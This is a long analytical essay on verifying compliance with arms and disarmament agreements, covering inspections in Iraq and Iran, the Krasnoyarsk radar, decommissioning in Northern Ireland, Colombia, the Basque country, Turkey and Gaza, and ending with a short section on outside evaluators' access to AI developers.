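The bargain had a political fault too. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once Iraq had disarmed. But in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said her government didn't agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations. In the illustration, B complied because doing so was worth 2. If A announces that it will never provide that benefit, B has much less reason to comply, however good the inspectors are.

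#### Is consent necessary?

Iraq never freely agreed to inspections, but UNSCOM still eliminated most of its banned weapons, so verification can start without free consent. However, the inspectors had no army and needed Iraq to tolerate them every day. When Iraq stopped cooperating, a short bombing campaign didn't get the inspectors back in, and it took an invasion force on the border to do so.

Koch and colleagues compared Iraq with Germany after each world war. Germany evaded the disarmament terms of 1919, which many Germans never considered legitimate, but West Germany accepted disarmament after 1945, when the victors had occupied the whole country. Koch and colleagues suggest that inspectors in a defeated country may need armed escorts with permission to use force. So force can replace consent, but only if it stays available for as long as the inspections last. At the extreme, the victors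 govern the country themselves and don't need anyone else's consent to inspect.

### Iran: accurate inspections after a broken bargain

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had much clearer rules for judging a breach. Iran promised six powers that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, in return for relief from sanctions. Power stations use uranium enriched to about that level, and bombs need about 90 percent.

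If Iran refused the IAEA access to a suspicious site, a joint commission of eight members could require Iran to open the site within 24 days. Five votes were enough, and the Western members had five. The negotiators also made sure that no Security Council member could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

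From January 2016 the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this by shipping some abroad. In March 2018 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told its Board of Governors that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

American law made the president, not the agency, responsible for certifying the deal. Donald Trump declined to certify it in October 2017, on the formal ground that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up, a judgement no inspector could confirm or refute. He withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018.

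#### What the inspectors could still do

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring that the deal had provided. It removed 27 cameras in 2022 and barred several experienced inspectors in 2023. But the NPT still obliged Iran to admit inspectors to its declared nuclear plants, and in November 2024 the IAEA (2024) was still regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

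Accurate verification can therefore outlast the agreement it serves, at least when it also serves another one. The IAEA could still measure how far Iran had departed from the 2015 limits. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported the agency's estimate that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. But while the agency could weigh uranium at declared plants, it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and therefore of what an undeclared plant might contain.

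On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said he had ordered preparations the previous November, so the vote probably didn't cause the attack. Even so, it became very hard to persuade Iran that the IAEA's findings were separate from the bombing.

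#### After the strikes

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). But Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions' return. The IAEA Board then passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports.

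A second war began on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, and the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). According to Iran, the United States resumed its attacks three weeks later. Iran let no inspectors into any nuclear facility over the summer.

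The IAEA Board had a legal duty to report Iran's breach to the Security Council, but had repeatedly delayed doing so since June 2025 to give Iran more time. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of four Western powers, argued in September that patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. The Board voted 23 to 3 that day, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

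The positions had barely moved by the end of November. The IAEA had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared uranium out of weapons work, and that it proposed a gradual return of inspectors. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the Western powers replied to Iran's safety concerns by quoting Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency couldn't demand inspections of sites under threat while it refused to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

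#### Iran's case against the verifier

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA made a fuller argument in September. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, said that the attacks had made safe access impossible, and that the law of treaties excuses a state from doing the impossible. He noted that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He also argued that the Board needed credible evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material.

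His point about safety has some force, since no one can promise that the bombing is over. His argument about evidence is weaker. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, so Iran has to make verification possible. Iran can also declare how much uranium it has left without admitting anyone to a bombed tunnel. It may fear that Israel and the United States would use a declaration to choose where to strike next, which is a serious drawback of disclosure but doesn't make a declaration impossible.

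Iran also questions the agency's independence. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, a commentary published in December 2026, reports that Tehran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. The history of UNSCOM makes the accusation easy to believe, whether or not it is true. Iran also says that Washington once threatened the IAEA's budget to protect Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. This charge has a basis, because the United States suspended its participation and payments in 1982 after the agency's annual conference rejected Israel's credentials. The suspension shows that a large contributor can put pressure on the agency, but not that anyone altered a finding about Iran.

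Threats of force brought inspectors back to Iraq in 2002 but have not brought them back to Iran. One likely reason is that Saddam could hope to avoid an invasion by admitting them. Iran has already been bombed twice, once while inspectors were working in the country. Its leaders may doubt that letting inspectors return would prevent a third attack, especially since they know that Saddam readmitted them and was overthrown anyway.

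### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union eventually admitted and reversed one serious breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, so that they couldn't help defend the interior against missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometers inland and faced across Siberia. After American satellites found it in 1983, Moscow claimed it was for tracking spacecraft.

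No third party was involved. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission, publicly called the radar a violation, and said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar had plainly violated the treaty.

This was the only one of the four disputes studied by Koch and colleagues that ended peacefully, and the only purely bilateral one. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious. Koch and colleagues think that if the allies had been parties to the treaty, they would probably not have kept up the demand for six years. This fits Roberts's point about who has a reason to respond. But Koch and colleagues allow that Moscow might have held out longer without the change to Gorbachev's government, so American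 persistence only partly explains the outcome.

### Is punishment the right answer?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, a lawyer and a former US defense official, thought that writers like Iklé were preparing for the wrong problem. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that most states comply with most treaties most of the time. States spend years negotiating a treaty and usually sign only if it suits their interests, and their officials then assume that the rules apply. When states fall short, the usual causes are an unclear text, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to make changes.

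On this "managerial" view, punishment is usually the wrong remedy. It is expensive and hard to organize, and it doesn't help a government that misread a clause or can't afford to dismantle its weapons. Chayes and Chayes recommended regular reporting, discussion of disputed conduct, technical help and, for a state that persists, growing pressure to justify itself to the others. In 2016, for example, the IAEA reported that Iran had slightly more heavy water than its nuclear deal allowed, Iran shipped some out, and the deal continued.

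George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" They accepted that compliance is common and that states rarely punish violations, but argued that this is because most treaties require little that the parties wouldn't have done anyway. If B was about to scrap 100 rusting missiles, it will keep its promise to scrap them, and nobody will need to punish it. The American cuts under the 2002 Moscow Treaty were much like this.

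They called a treaty "deep" when it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise have done. Such a treaty also tends to offer a larger reward for cheating, so it needs a stronger threat to sustain it. In the illustration where a response is certain, if undetected cheating brings B 10 instead of 5 and all else is equal, the chance of detection has to be above 0.53 instead of 0.3. A high rate of compliance with easy promises is therefore weak evidence of how many governments would keep hard ones.

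This reply seems right about selection, but depth is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. An analyst who calls every well-kept treaty shallow makes the theory impossible to refute. The INF Treaty is hard to describe as shallow, because Moscow destroyed missiles that it would probably have kept otherwise. The treaty is also hard to reconcile with the managerial view, since neither misunderstanding nor lack of means explains Russia's later cruise missile.

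The case of the Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports each side. Six years of discussion failed to remove the radar while Moscow saw no disadvantage in keeping it. Moscow finally gave it up under the pressure of losing a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, but that pressure was milder than anything Iklé meant by punishment, and it ended when the violation did. Iraq faced far harsher penalties, but after 1997 it had good reason to think they would continue whether or not it complied. Penalties that a government expects to continue regardless give it no reason to comply, even if inspectors would report its compliance.

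## Disarming armed groups: the order of political and military steps

A state that signs an arms treaty usually keeps an army, so it can rearm or retaliate if its rival cheats. The earlier examples with A and B rely on this assumption. A rebel group that gives up its weapons may be unable to do either, so it cares very much about what it gets before it hands over the last of them.

Sequencing is the agreed order in which the parties perform their obligations and the checks take place. Reciprocity means that each party's step depends on a step by the other. An agreement can have sequencing without reciprocity. For example, if rebels must disarm in March and the government must release prisoners in June, the order is clear, but the rebels have no way to respond if the government fails to release the prisoners.

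### Why going first is dangerous

The political scientist Barbara Walter, in "The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement" (1997), observed that from 1940 to 1990 negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. She thought the difference came from what happens to the armies afterward. Each army can go home after a war between states, but the two sides in a civil war have to live under one government, so the rebels must usually disband their forces. They then lose their protection against attack and their means of punishing the government if it breaks its other promises. Even a government that intends to keep its word can't prove this in advance, so rebels who see the danger may prefer to keep fighting.

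Walter concluded that civil war settlements need an outside power that will guarantee the fighters' safety while they disarm, by force if necessary. Inspectors alone can't provide this guarantee. They can tell the government how many rifles the rebels have given up, but they have no way to assure the rebels of how the government will behave next year.

Splitting disarmament into steps reduces the armed group's risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a group gains 6 if the government honors the whole agreement and loses 12 if it disarms completely and the government then reneges. If the group must give up all its weapons first, it should agree only if it thinks the government is at least 67 percent likely to keep its word. If the two sides instead trade weapons for concessions in four equal steps, the group risks only 3 in the first step. A likelihood of 33 percent is then enough, provided the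 group expects a government that delivers the first quarter of the concessions to deliver the rest.

But the four quarters probably don't matter equally. A group with a quarter of its weapons left may still be able to defend its own neighborhoods, while a group with none can't. Suppose that, if the government reneged, the harm to the group would be 1 for each of the first three quarters it had given up and 9 for the last. By the last exchange, the group already has most of the concessions and stands to gain only another 1.5. It should go ahead only if it is at least 86 percent confident that the government will keep its word. If the government has held back half of its concessions for the end, the threshold is 75 percent. Small steps therefore make it easier to start disarming but may leave the parties stuck near the end.

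### The UN's four preconditions

The United Nations guides its missions on disarming armed groups through the Integrated Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration Standards. Disarmament collects the weapons, demobilization releases fighters from their units, and reintegration helps them enter civilian life. The UN first published the standards in 2006, launched a revised edition in 2019, and has updated individual modules since.

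The revised edition lists four preconditions for a full program: a negotiated ceasefire or peace agreement that provides a framework, "trust in the peace process", the parties' willingness to take part, and "a minimum guarantee of security". Where these are missing, the UN still recommends other measures, such as local projects to reduce violence, or schemes in which fighters store their weapons under supervision without giving them up.

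An outsider can check fairly easily whether an agreement exists and whether fighters are being attacked. Willingness is harder to use as a test, because if it is inferred from whether a group disarms, it can't explain why the group did or didn't. A group may also be willing to disarm only after a police reform, which the government may describe as plain refusal.

Trust in the process is useful because it doesn't require trust in the opponent. Rebels who think the government is dishonest may still expect it to keep its commitments while a foreign ally is watching. The standards don't specify how much of this trust is enough, but the illustration suggests that the amount needed depends on the order of the steps.

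The four conditions also leave out the later effects of the incentives used to win over an armed group. According to a newer UN module on the politics of disarmament, cited in *DDR and Post-War Politics* (Whiting and Whiting, 2022), these incentives can weaken political institutions. Releasing a group's prisoners, for example, may persuade its members to disarm but also convince their victims that the settlement is unjust.

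### Northern Ireland: weapons before talks

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for about 25 years to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite it with the rest of Ireland. Gerry Adams led its political wing, Sinn Féin. Unionists, most of them Protestants, wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and loyalist armed groups fought for the same goal. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994.

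John Major, the British prime minister, wanted proof that the IRA's ceasefire was permanent. On March 7, 1995, his Northern Ireland secretary, Patrick Mayhew, said that before Sinn Féin could join talks, the IRA must accept decommissioning (putting weapons permanently beyond use) in principle, agree on a timetable and give up some weapons.

Leahy (2025), in *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning*, used British and Irish state papers, memoirs and new interviews to explain why the IRA refused to hand over weapons before talks. Republicans believed, accurately in his view, that they had not lost the war, and they regarded disarming first as surrender. Their leaders also feared that the movement would split, as it had several times before. Major presented his government as a neutral facilitator, though it depended on unionist votes in Parliament and its soldiers were still patrolling republican areas.

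The *Mitchell Report* of January 1996, written by an international body under the former US senator George Mitchell, concluded that no paramilitary group would give up any arms before all-party negotiations. It suggested that the parties disarm and negotiate in parallel. The British prime minister, John Major, responded by proposing an election in Northern Ireland first. On February 9 the IRA ended its ceasefire and bombed London's Docklands.

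Tony Blair became prime minister in May 1997 with a majority that did not depend on unionists. He offered Sinn Féin a quick entry to the talks without prior disarmament, and the IRA restored its ceasefire in July. The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement the following April, before the IRA had given up any weapons. So prior disarmament, which Major had insisted on, was not necessary for a settlement. Leahy thinks Major could have reached the same settlement two years earlier, but that is much less certain because Major depended on unionist votes.

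### A commission with nothing to verify

On September 24, 1997, the two governments set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) under a retired Canadian general, John de Chastelain. The IICD's *Initial Report* described how its members would travel to a site, identify the weapons, record their type and quantity, and cut up the guns with a torch. The law forbade forensic tests on surrendered weapons, so that they could not be used to convict whoever had fired them. Most of the people the commission consulted expected the groups to reveal where their weapons were or destroy them while the commission watched, and none expected the groups to hand them over.

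The IICD also repeated six guidelines from Mitchell's body, including that disarmament should be fully verifiable and should suggest "neither victory nor defeat". These two aims later conflicted. The commission correctly judged that the basic difficulty was "not technical but psychological". Its procedures were ready about four years before the IRA gave up any weapons.

The Good Friday Agreement called for decommissioning within two years of the referendums of May 1998, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". It did not specify which side should act first. Unionists wanted the IRA to give up weapons before they shared power with Sinn Féin, and their leader, David Trimble, relied on a private letter from Blair, which he took as a promise of this. Republicans answered that the agreement contained no such condition and that Sinn Féin could not give the IRA orders.

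Trimble at first refused to form a government. Mitchell returned in 1999 and, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, recommended three steps on a single day, in this order: power would pass to Northern Ireland, the new ministers would meet, and the armed groups would appoint representatives to deal with the commission. The ministers took office that December. By February 2000 the IRA still had not disarmed, and the British government suspended the new institutions. The May 2000 deadline passed too.

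As an intermediate step, the IRA then offered to let Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, later president of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps. They made three inspections between June 2000 and May 2001, and reported that the weapons were secure and that nobody could use them without the inspectors finding out. The IRA kept its weapons, so it gave up little protection, while others gained some evidence that it was not preparing to fight. The offer was enough to restore the power-sharing government at the end of May 2000, but it did not satisfy Trimble for long, and he resigned as first minister in mid-2001.

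On October 23, 2001, the commission announced that it had watched the IRA put some weapons beyond use. The Irish Times' *Commission report in full* shows how little it could disclose. The commission called the event "significant" and mentioned arms, ammunition and explosives, but did not specify the amount.

### Who was waiting for whom?

Leahy mostly blames the British government and the unionists for the delay. The agreement had called for a published plan to reduce the British military presence, but none appeared for more than two years. Republicans cared particularly about the army's watchtowers in South Armagh, an IRA stronghold. In June 1998 Irish officials told the British commander, Rupert Smith, that leaving the towers up would help the republican splinter groups opposed to peace. Smith replied, "you'll not get me off those hills". An IRA bomb had injured him there in 1978, and he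 was responsible for his soldiers' safety.

Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, thought the army should give way and was surprised when Blair didn't overrule it. In December 2000 London finally produced a plan, but it would take effect only after the IRA had partly disarmed, while the IRA wanted London to move first.

Leahy considers the Weston Park talks of July 2001 the turning point. Afterwards the British and Irish governments named particular towers and bases for demolition and promised to carry out police reform. Within days the IRA agreed with the commission on a method of disarmament. It withdrew the offer after unionists rejected it, but went ahead with disarmament in October.

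Other historians think the IRA held on to its weapons to extract concessions. They emphasize that the Colombian authorities arrested three Irish republicans in August 2001 on suspicion of helping the FARC guerrillas, and that the September 11 attacks turned American opinion sharply against armed groups. Whiting and Whiting combine the motives, arguing that delay let the leaders appease hardliners, protect themselves against a British change of mind, and keep their bargaining power.

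The archives strongly support the view that British delay mattered between 1998 and 2001, but they give less support to Leahy's view of Weston Park. The promised demolitions depended on "a significant reduction in the level of threat", and there was still no final date for the army's withdrawal to barracks. For seven years the IRA had demanded a full timetable, yet it began to disarm without one. Powell's judgment that the IRA would have disarmed anyway, but that September 11 sped up the process, seems about right.

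Fear of betrayal and a wish for concessions are also hard to tell apart, because a group with either motive will keep its weapons until the other side delivers. Four of Leahy's six interviewees were republicans, though one had opposed the leadership's course. The British papers he could use end in 2001, so they can't show how the IRA responded after more of the towers came down.

### Secrecy as the price of cooperation

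The IRA carried out further acts of decommissioning in April 2002 and October 2003. The October 2003 act was part of a planned series of steps to restore the power-sharing government, which had collapsed again. Trimble wanted to know what the IRA had destroyed, but de Chastelain had promised confidentiality and could speak only of light, medium and heavy ordnance. The journalist Rowan recounts in *Impossible Peace 2* that the arrangement failed. The IRA had taken its step and the commission had verified it, but the unionists, who were supposed to respond, could not judge how large the step was.

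The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which overtook Trimble's party that year, asked for photographs. The IRA called this a demand for humiliation. The DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, gave some support to that claim in November 2004, when he said that the IRA should wear "sackcloth and ashes" in public. The IRA feared that its own supporters would see a photograph as a picture of surrender. In arms control, the concern is that access will help an enemy attack, but the IRA had little reason to fear this from a photograph of a wrecked machine gun.

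Pressure on the IRA grew after a huge bank robbery in Belfast in December 2004, which the police blamed on the group, and the murder of a Catholic man, Robert McCartney, by IRA members the next month. On July 28, 2005, the IRA announced the end of its armed campaign and told its representative to finish decommissioning. A Catholic priest, Alec Reid, and a former Methodist president, Harold Good, witnessed the work, which took place at secret locations in the second half of September.

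At a press conference on September 26, de Chastelain refused to describe the method of decommissioning, but he said that he and his Finnish colleague, Tauno Nieminen, had handled every weapon to identify, count and weigh the material, according to CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005). They were not legally allowed to record serial numbers. In its report, printed in The Irish Times' *IICD report*, the commission stated that the total was consistent with estimates from the British and Irish security forces and that it believed this was the IRA's whole arsenal.

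There was strong evidence that the IRA's weapons had been destroyed but weaker evidence that none remained, because there was no reliable baseline declaration. The security forces had given the commission estimated ranges. If a range were 800 to 1,200 rifles, a count of 1,000 would be consistent with it even if the IRA had kept 200. De Chastelain admitted that he could not be certain. He relied partly on the IRA's assurance and partly on what he had seen. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many sizes, which suggested that members had collected it from hiding places all over the country.

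In their *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid* (2005), the two clergymen said that they had watched the process minute by minute, that the IRA had not appointed them, and that its arms were gone "beyond any shadow of doubt". Their account was good evidence that the commission had not invented the event, but they knew no more than the commission did about weapons that nobody had brought. The DUP had also wanted a different witness, whose presence might have convinced more of its voters.

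De Chastelain said he didn't think any decommissioning events would have happened without the secrecy. This is plausible, but he had agreed to the secrecy himself, and nobody tested how much openness the IRA would have accepted under the pressure of 2005. He had stopped asking for photographs because he knew the IRA would refuse.

Paisley complained that the public still did not know how many guns the IRA had destroyed. Intelligence reports soon suggested that some members had kept handguns, and the commission had to address this in January 2006, as The Irish Times' *Independent commission on decommissioning its report in full* records. Yet in May 2007 Paisley entered government with Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness without photographs or an inventory of the destroyed weapons.

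Part of the reason is probably that unionists had other evidence by then. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* describes a separate Independent Monitoring Commission, which the two governments agreed to create in 2003 and which reported regularly on the armed groups' activities. It could report whether the IRA was still recruiting, robbing or beating people, and a year or two without such activity may reassure people more than a list of weapons. In January 2007, Sinn Féin also agreed to support the police, as unionists had demanded.

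#### The inventory that nobody published

De Chastelain told reporters in 2005 that the two governments would receive the inventories when the commission finished its work. The loyalist groups disarmed in 2009 and early 2010, and the commission closed in March 2011. Its final report, published that July, contained no inventory, and the governments did not receive one. Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* quoted the commission's concern that details could "encourage attacks on those groups which have taken risks for peace". The commission also worried about discouraging groups that had yet to disarm. It left the records with the US State Department.

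The Irish Times' *Robinson demands publication of list of decommissioned weapons* reported that Peter Robinson, Paisley's successor as first minister, objected. He had some reason to, since unionists had waited six years for a list the commission had led them to expect. The Irish government supported the decision and said decommissioning was "as complete as it could be", according to MerrionStreet's *Minister Shatter publishes the Final Report of Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*. It added that the two governments can have the record released whenever they think it appropriate.

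The commission's reasoning made sense in 2011, when splinter groups were still killing people. But there was no date or event after which the list would become public, so secrecy could be justified indefinitely. If the parties had agreed at the start to publish totals after ten years, the IRA would still have avoided the pictures it feared.

#### What Northern Ireland implies for Walter

The IRA gave up its arsenal while the loyalist groups kept theirs for another four years, and no foreign army was ready to protect Catholic districts. In this respect, it did what a group should refuse to do according to Walter's argument. Some republicans made the same argument. Leahy reports that older men at a meeting in Belfast urged the IRA not to leave them defenseless, as they believed they had been in 1969, when loyalists burned Catholic homes.

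The IRA may have been able to take the risk because disarmament was partly reversible. De Chastelain pointed out that the explosives it had used in the previous ten years were mostly home-made, from ingredients anyone could buy in a farm shop and a grocery. The IRA was also getting a reformed police force and a place in government. Walter's argument applies better to a rebel army that would lose its territory if it disarmed.

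### Colombia: a count in public

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) were such an army, and they had particular reason to fear disarmament. In 1985, during an earlier peace process, they had helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union. Over the following years, paramilitaries, drug traffickers and state agents killed thousands of its members.

At the joint request of the Colombian government and the FARC, the UN Security Council approved a mission in January 2016 to monitor their final peace agreement, ten months before it was concluded. Government officers, FARC members and unarmed UN observers monitored the ceasefire together, so the FARC could help judge whether the army was keeping it. The UN led the work and settled disagreements. Only the UN received and stored the FARC's weapons, so the FARC did not have to hand them over to the army.

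From December 1, 2016, the fighters had 180 days to gather in rural camps and give up their weapons in stages. An amnesty law passed before the end of December, so they had received one important concession before the first weapons collection. Many camps were still unfinished when the fighters arrived. The parties allowed the schedule to slip, and by June 27, 2017, the UN had certified that it held more than 7,000 individual weapons. It finished collecting that summer with nearly 9,000, including those from hidden caches, and published the numbers.

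The FARC accepted the kind of openness that the IRA had refused, partly because the weapons went into UN containers and then into monuments, which let the group present the handover as a contribution to peace. The FARC had also agreed to the UN's role while it was still armed and could bargain over the details.

Disarmament did not make former FARC members safe. By 2024 the UN had recorded the killing of more than 400 of them, and some commanders had taken up arms again. An unarmed mission could verify what the FARC gave up and report the murders afterwards, but it could not guard thousands of people across the countryside. Individual members therefore did face the vulnerability Walter describes, even though the FARC disarmed without the armed guarantor her theory calls for.

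### ETA: verification that one side rejected

In October 2011, the armed group ETA ended its campaign for an independent Basque country, in which it had killed more than 800 people. An International Verification Commission had formed a few weeks earlier under Ram Manikkalingam, a Sri Lankan peace adviser. ETA accepted the commission, but the Spanish government did not. The government maintained that ETA had lost, that there was nothing to negotiate, and that the police could verify the group's disappearance.

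In February 2014 the commission released a video in which two masked ETA members showed its representatives a small collection of guns and explosives that they had put out of use. A Spanish court called the verifiers as witnesses, and they testified that the ETA members had taken the weapons away afterwards. The event had almost none of the features that made the Northern Irish commission useful. No law protected the verifiers or the weapons, and there was no official estimate to compare with the count. Madrid had promised nothing in return, so it did not have to respond to the commission's findings.

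In December 2016 French police arrested several Basque civilians who were preparing to destroy ETA weapons themselves. On April 8, 2017, intermediaries gave the French authorities the locations of eight caches, and the police recovered about 3.5 tonnes of arms, explosives and other material. ETA dissolved itself the following year.

ETA disarmed without a peace agreement or reciprocal steps by Spain, which counts against treating the UN's first precondition as a general rule. But police in France and Spain had arrested one of its leaders after another, and ETA's political allies did better in elections without it, so the case doesn't show that other groups would disarm without concessions. A government that has nearly defeated a group can refuse to negotiate with it and wait, which Major's government could not do with the IRA.

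The commission helped ETA show its supporters and the Basque public that it was ending its armed campaign in an orderly way. But the commission's reports did nothing to convince the Spanish government, and the French police produced the evidence that both the Spanish and French governments accepted.

### The PKK: a group that moved first

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) fought Turkey for four decades. In February 2025 its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on the group to disarm and dissolve, and in May it announced that it would. On July 11 about 30 fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq. In October the PKK said it was withdrawing its forces from Turkey.

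No published agreement set out what Turkey would do in return. The Turkish parliament created a commission in August 2025 to discuss legal changes. The PKK wanted laws that would let its members return home and take part in politics, while the government first wanted to know that they had disarmed. In February 2026 the commission recommended legal reforms, but linked them to confirmation by the state that the group had laid down its arms.

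That makes one of the parties the verifier. Turkey will presumably believe its own intelligence service, so the arrangement may satisfy the people who have to pass the laws. It offers the PKK much less, because if Ankara decides that the fighters have given up too few weapons, nobody independent can contradict it, and the fighters have no agreed standard to appeal to. By burning 30 weapons, the PKK signaled good intent but gave up very little, since it had thousands of fighters. In the illustration, this is the easy first step, and the harder ones come later.

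### Gaza: agreed words and a disputed order

Donald Trump's September 2025 plan for Gaza used terms from the disarmament process in Northern Ireland. It called for "placing weapons permanently beyond use through an agreed process of decommissioning", with independent monitors to verify this and money to buy weapons back. It did not name the monitors. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas began on October 10. On November 17 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2803, which endorsed the plan and authorized an international force to help demilitarize the territory. The Israeli army was to withdraw in stages linked to demilitarization.

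Hamas objected that a force with orders to disarm it would no longer be neutral. Northern Ireland's commission could wait for years and had no power to make anyone give up weapons. Unionists saw that lack of power as a weakness, but it was a large part of why the IRA would deal with the commission. A force that may both compel and verify has more authority, but it is less likely to get the armed group's consent because it needs that consent less.

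The other obstacle was the order of the steps. Israel wanted Hamas to disarm before Israeli forces withdrew, while Hamas wanted an Israeli withdrawal and a path to a Palestinian state before it gave up its weapons. Leahy noted reports in October 2025 that Hamas might accept the decommissioning of certain weapons. In December a Hamas official spoke of freezing or storing them, which resembles the arms-dump inspections of 2000. Washington announced in January 2026 that the plan had entered its second phase, which included demilitarization, although Hamas had not accepted a timetable for it.

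Storing weapons under seal could be a useful first step in Gaza, because Hamas would give up little and Israel would gain some information. But it would suit Israel badly as a last step, because Israeli leaders said they would not leave Hamas with an arsenal it could reopen. The inspected dumps in Ireland also held the weapons of a group that had already been on ceasefire for almost three years, while Hamas had been at war until October 2025. The danger Walter describes also applies to both sides in Gaza. A disarmed Hamas would face Israel and its Palestinian rivals, and Israel fears that incomplete disarmament would leave it open to another attack like that of October 7, 2023.

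### Whether verification bodies improve implementation

Single cases can't show how much a verifier usually contributes, but the Peace Accords Matrix, a project at the University of Notre Dame, allows a broader comparison. Its researchers divided the contents of 34 comprehensive peace agreements from 1989 to 2012, including Northern Ireland's, into 51 kinds of provision. They then scored how far the parties had carried out each provision in each year after the signing.

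Madhav Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty used these data in "Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords" (2017) to test statistically whether parties carry out more of an agreement when it contains safeguards, including a verification mechanism, a dispute settlement procedure and temporary power-sharing. They found that the safeguards were associated with higher implementation.

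This is some evidence that verification helps, but easier agreements may simply get better monitors. Suppose there are 20 easy agreements, whose parties carry out 80 percent of the terms with or without a verifier, and 20 hard ones, whose parties carry out 40 percent. If 15 of the easy agreements and 5 of the hard ones have a verifier, the parties carry out an average of 70 percent of the terms with a verifier and 50 percent without. The 20-point difference arises because more of the easy agreements have verifiers, not because verification has any effect.

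A simple comparison can also make verifiers look less useful than they are, if they tend to go to the more difficult cases. Virginia Page Fortna found this pattern among peacekeepers in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008). Controlling for the length of the war or the number of deaths deals with part of the problem. But researchers can't easily measure how much the leaders wanted peace, which probably affects both whether they accept a verifier and whether they keep their promises.

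The sample is also smaller than the 340 observations make it appear. They are ten yearly scores for each of 34 agreements, and the parties decided whether to have a verifier only once per agreement, so a few unusual cases could change the result.

The descriptions behind the Peace Accords Matrix scores contain an error on Northern Ireland. The verification page repeats, under 2001 and 2002, a sentence saying that no decommissioning took place in 1998, while the disarmament page correctly records the IRA's first act of decommissioning in October 2001. The error may not affect the scores, but it is a reason to check them against the original reports.

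A better comparison would be between implementation before and after a verifier starts receiving cooperation. In Northern Ireland, the commission existed from 1997 but verified no IRA disarmament until 2001. A study that records only whether a verifier exists would count those four years as years with verification.

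## Audits of AI developers: shared auditors and the terms companies set

Outside evaluators of AI companies had to wait for access, as Northern Ireland's disarmament commission had to wait for weapons. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had tried informal evaluations with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have them. In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, on terms the companies largely set.

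### What an outsider can check

A model test examines the AI system itself. The evaluator gets a finished or nearly finished model and tries, for example, to make it help with a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations run on models to confirm or add to the evidence for claims about their safety.

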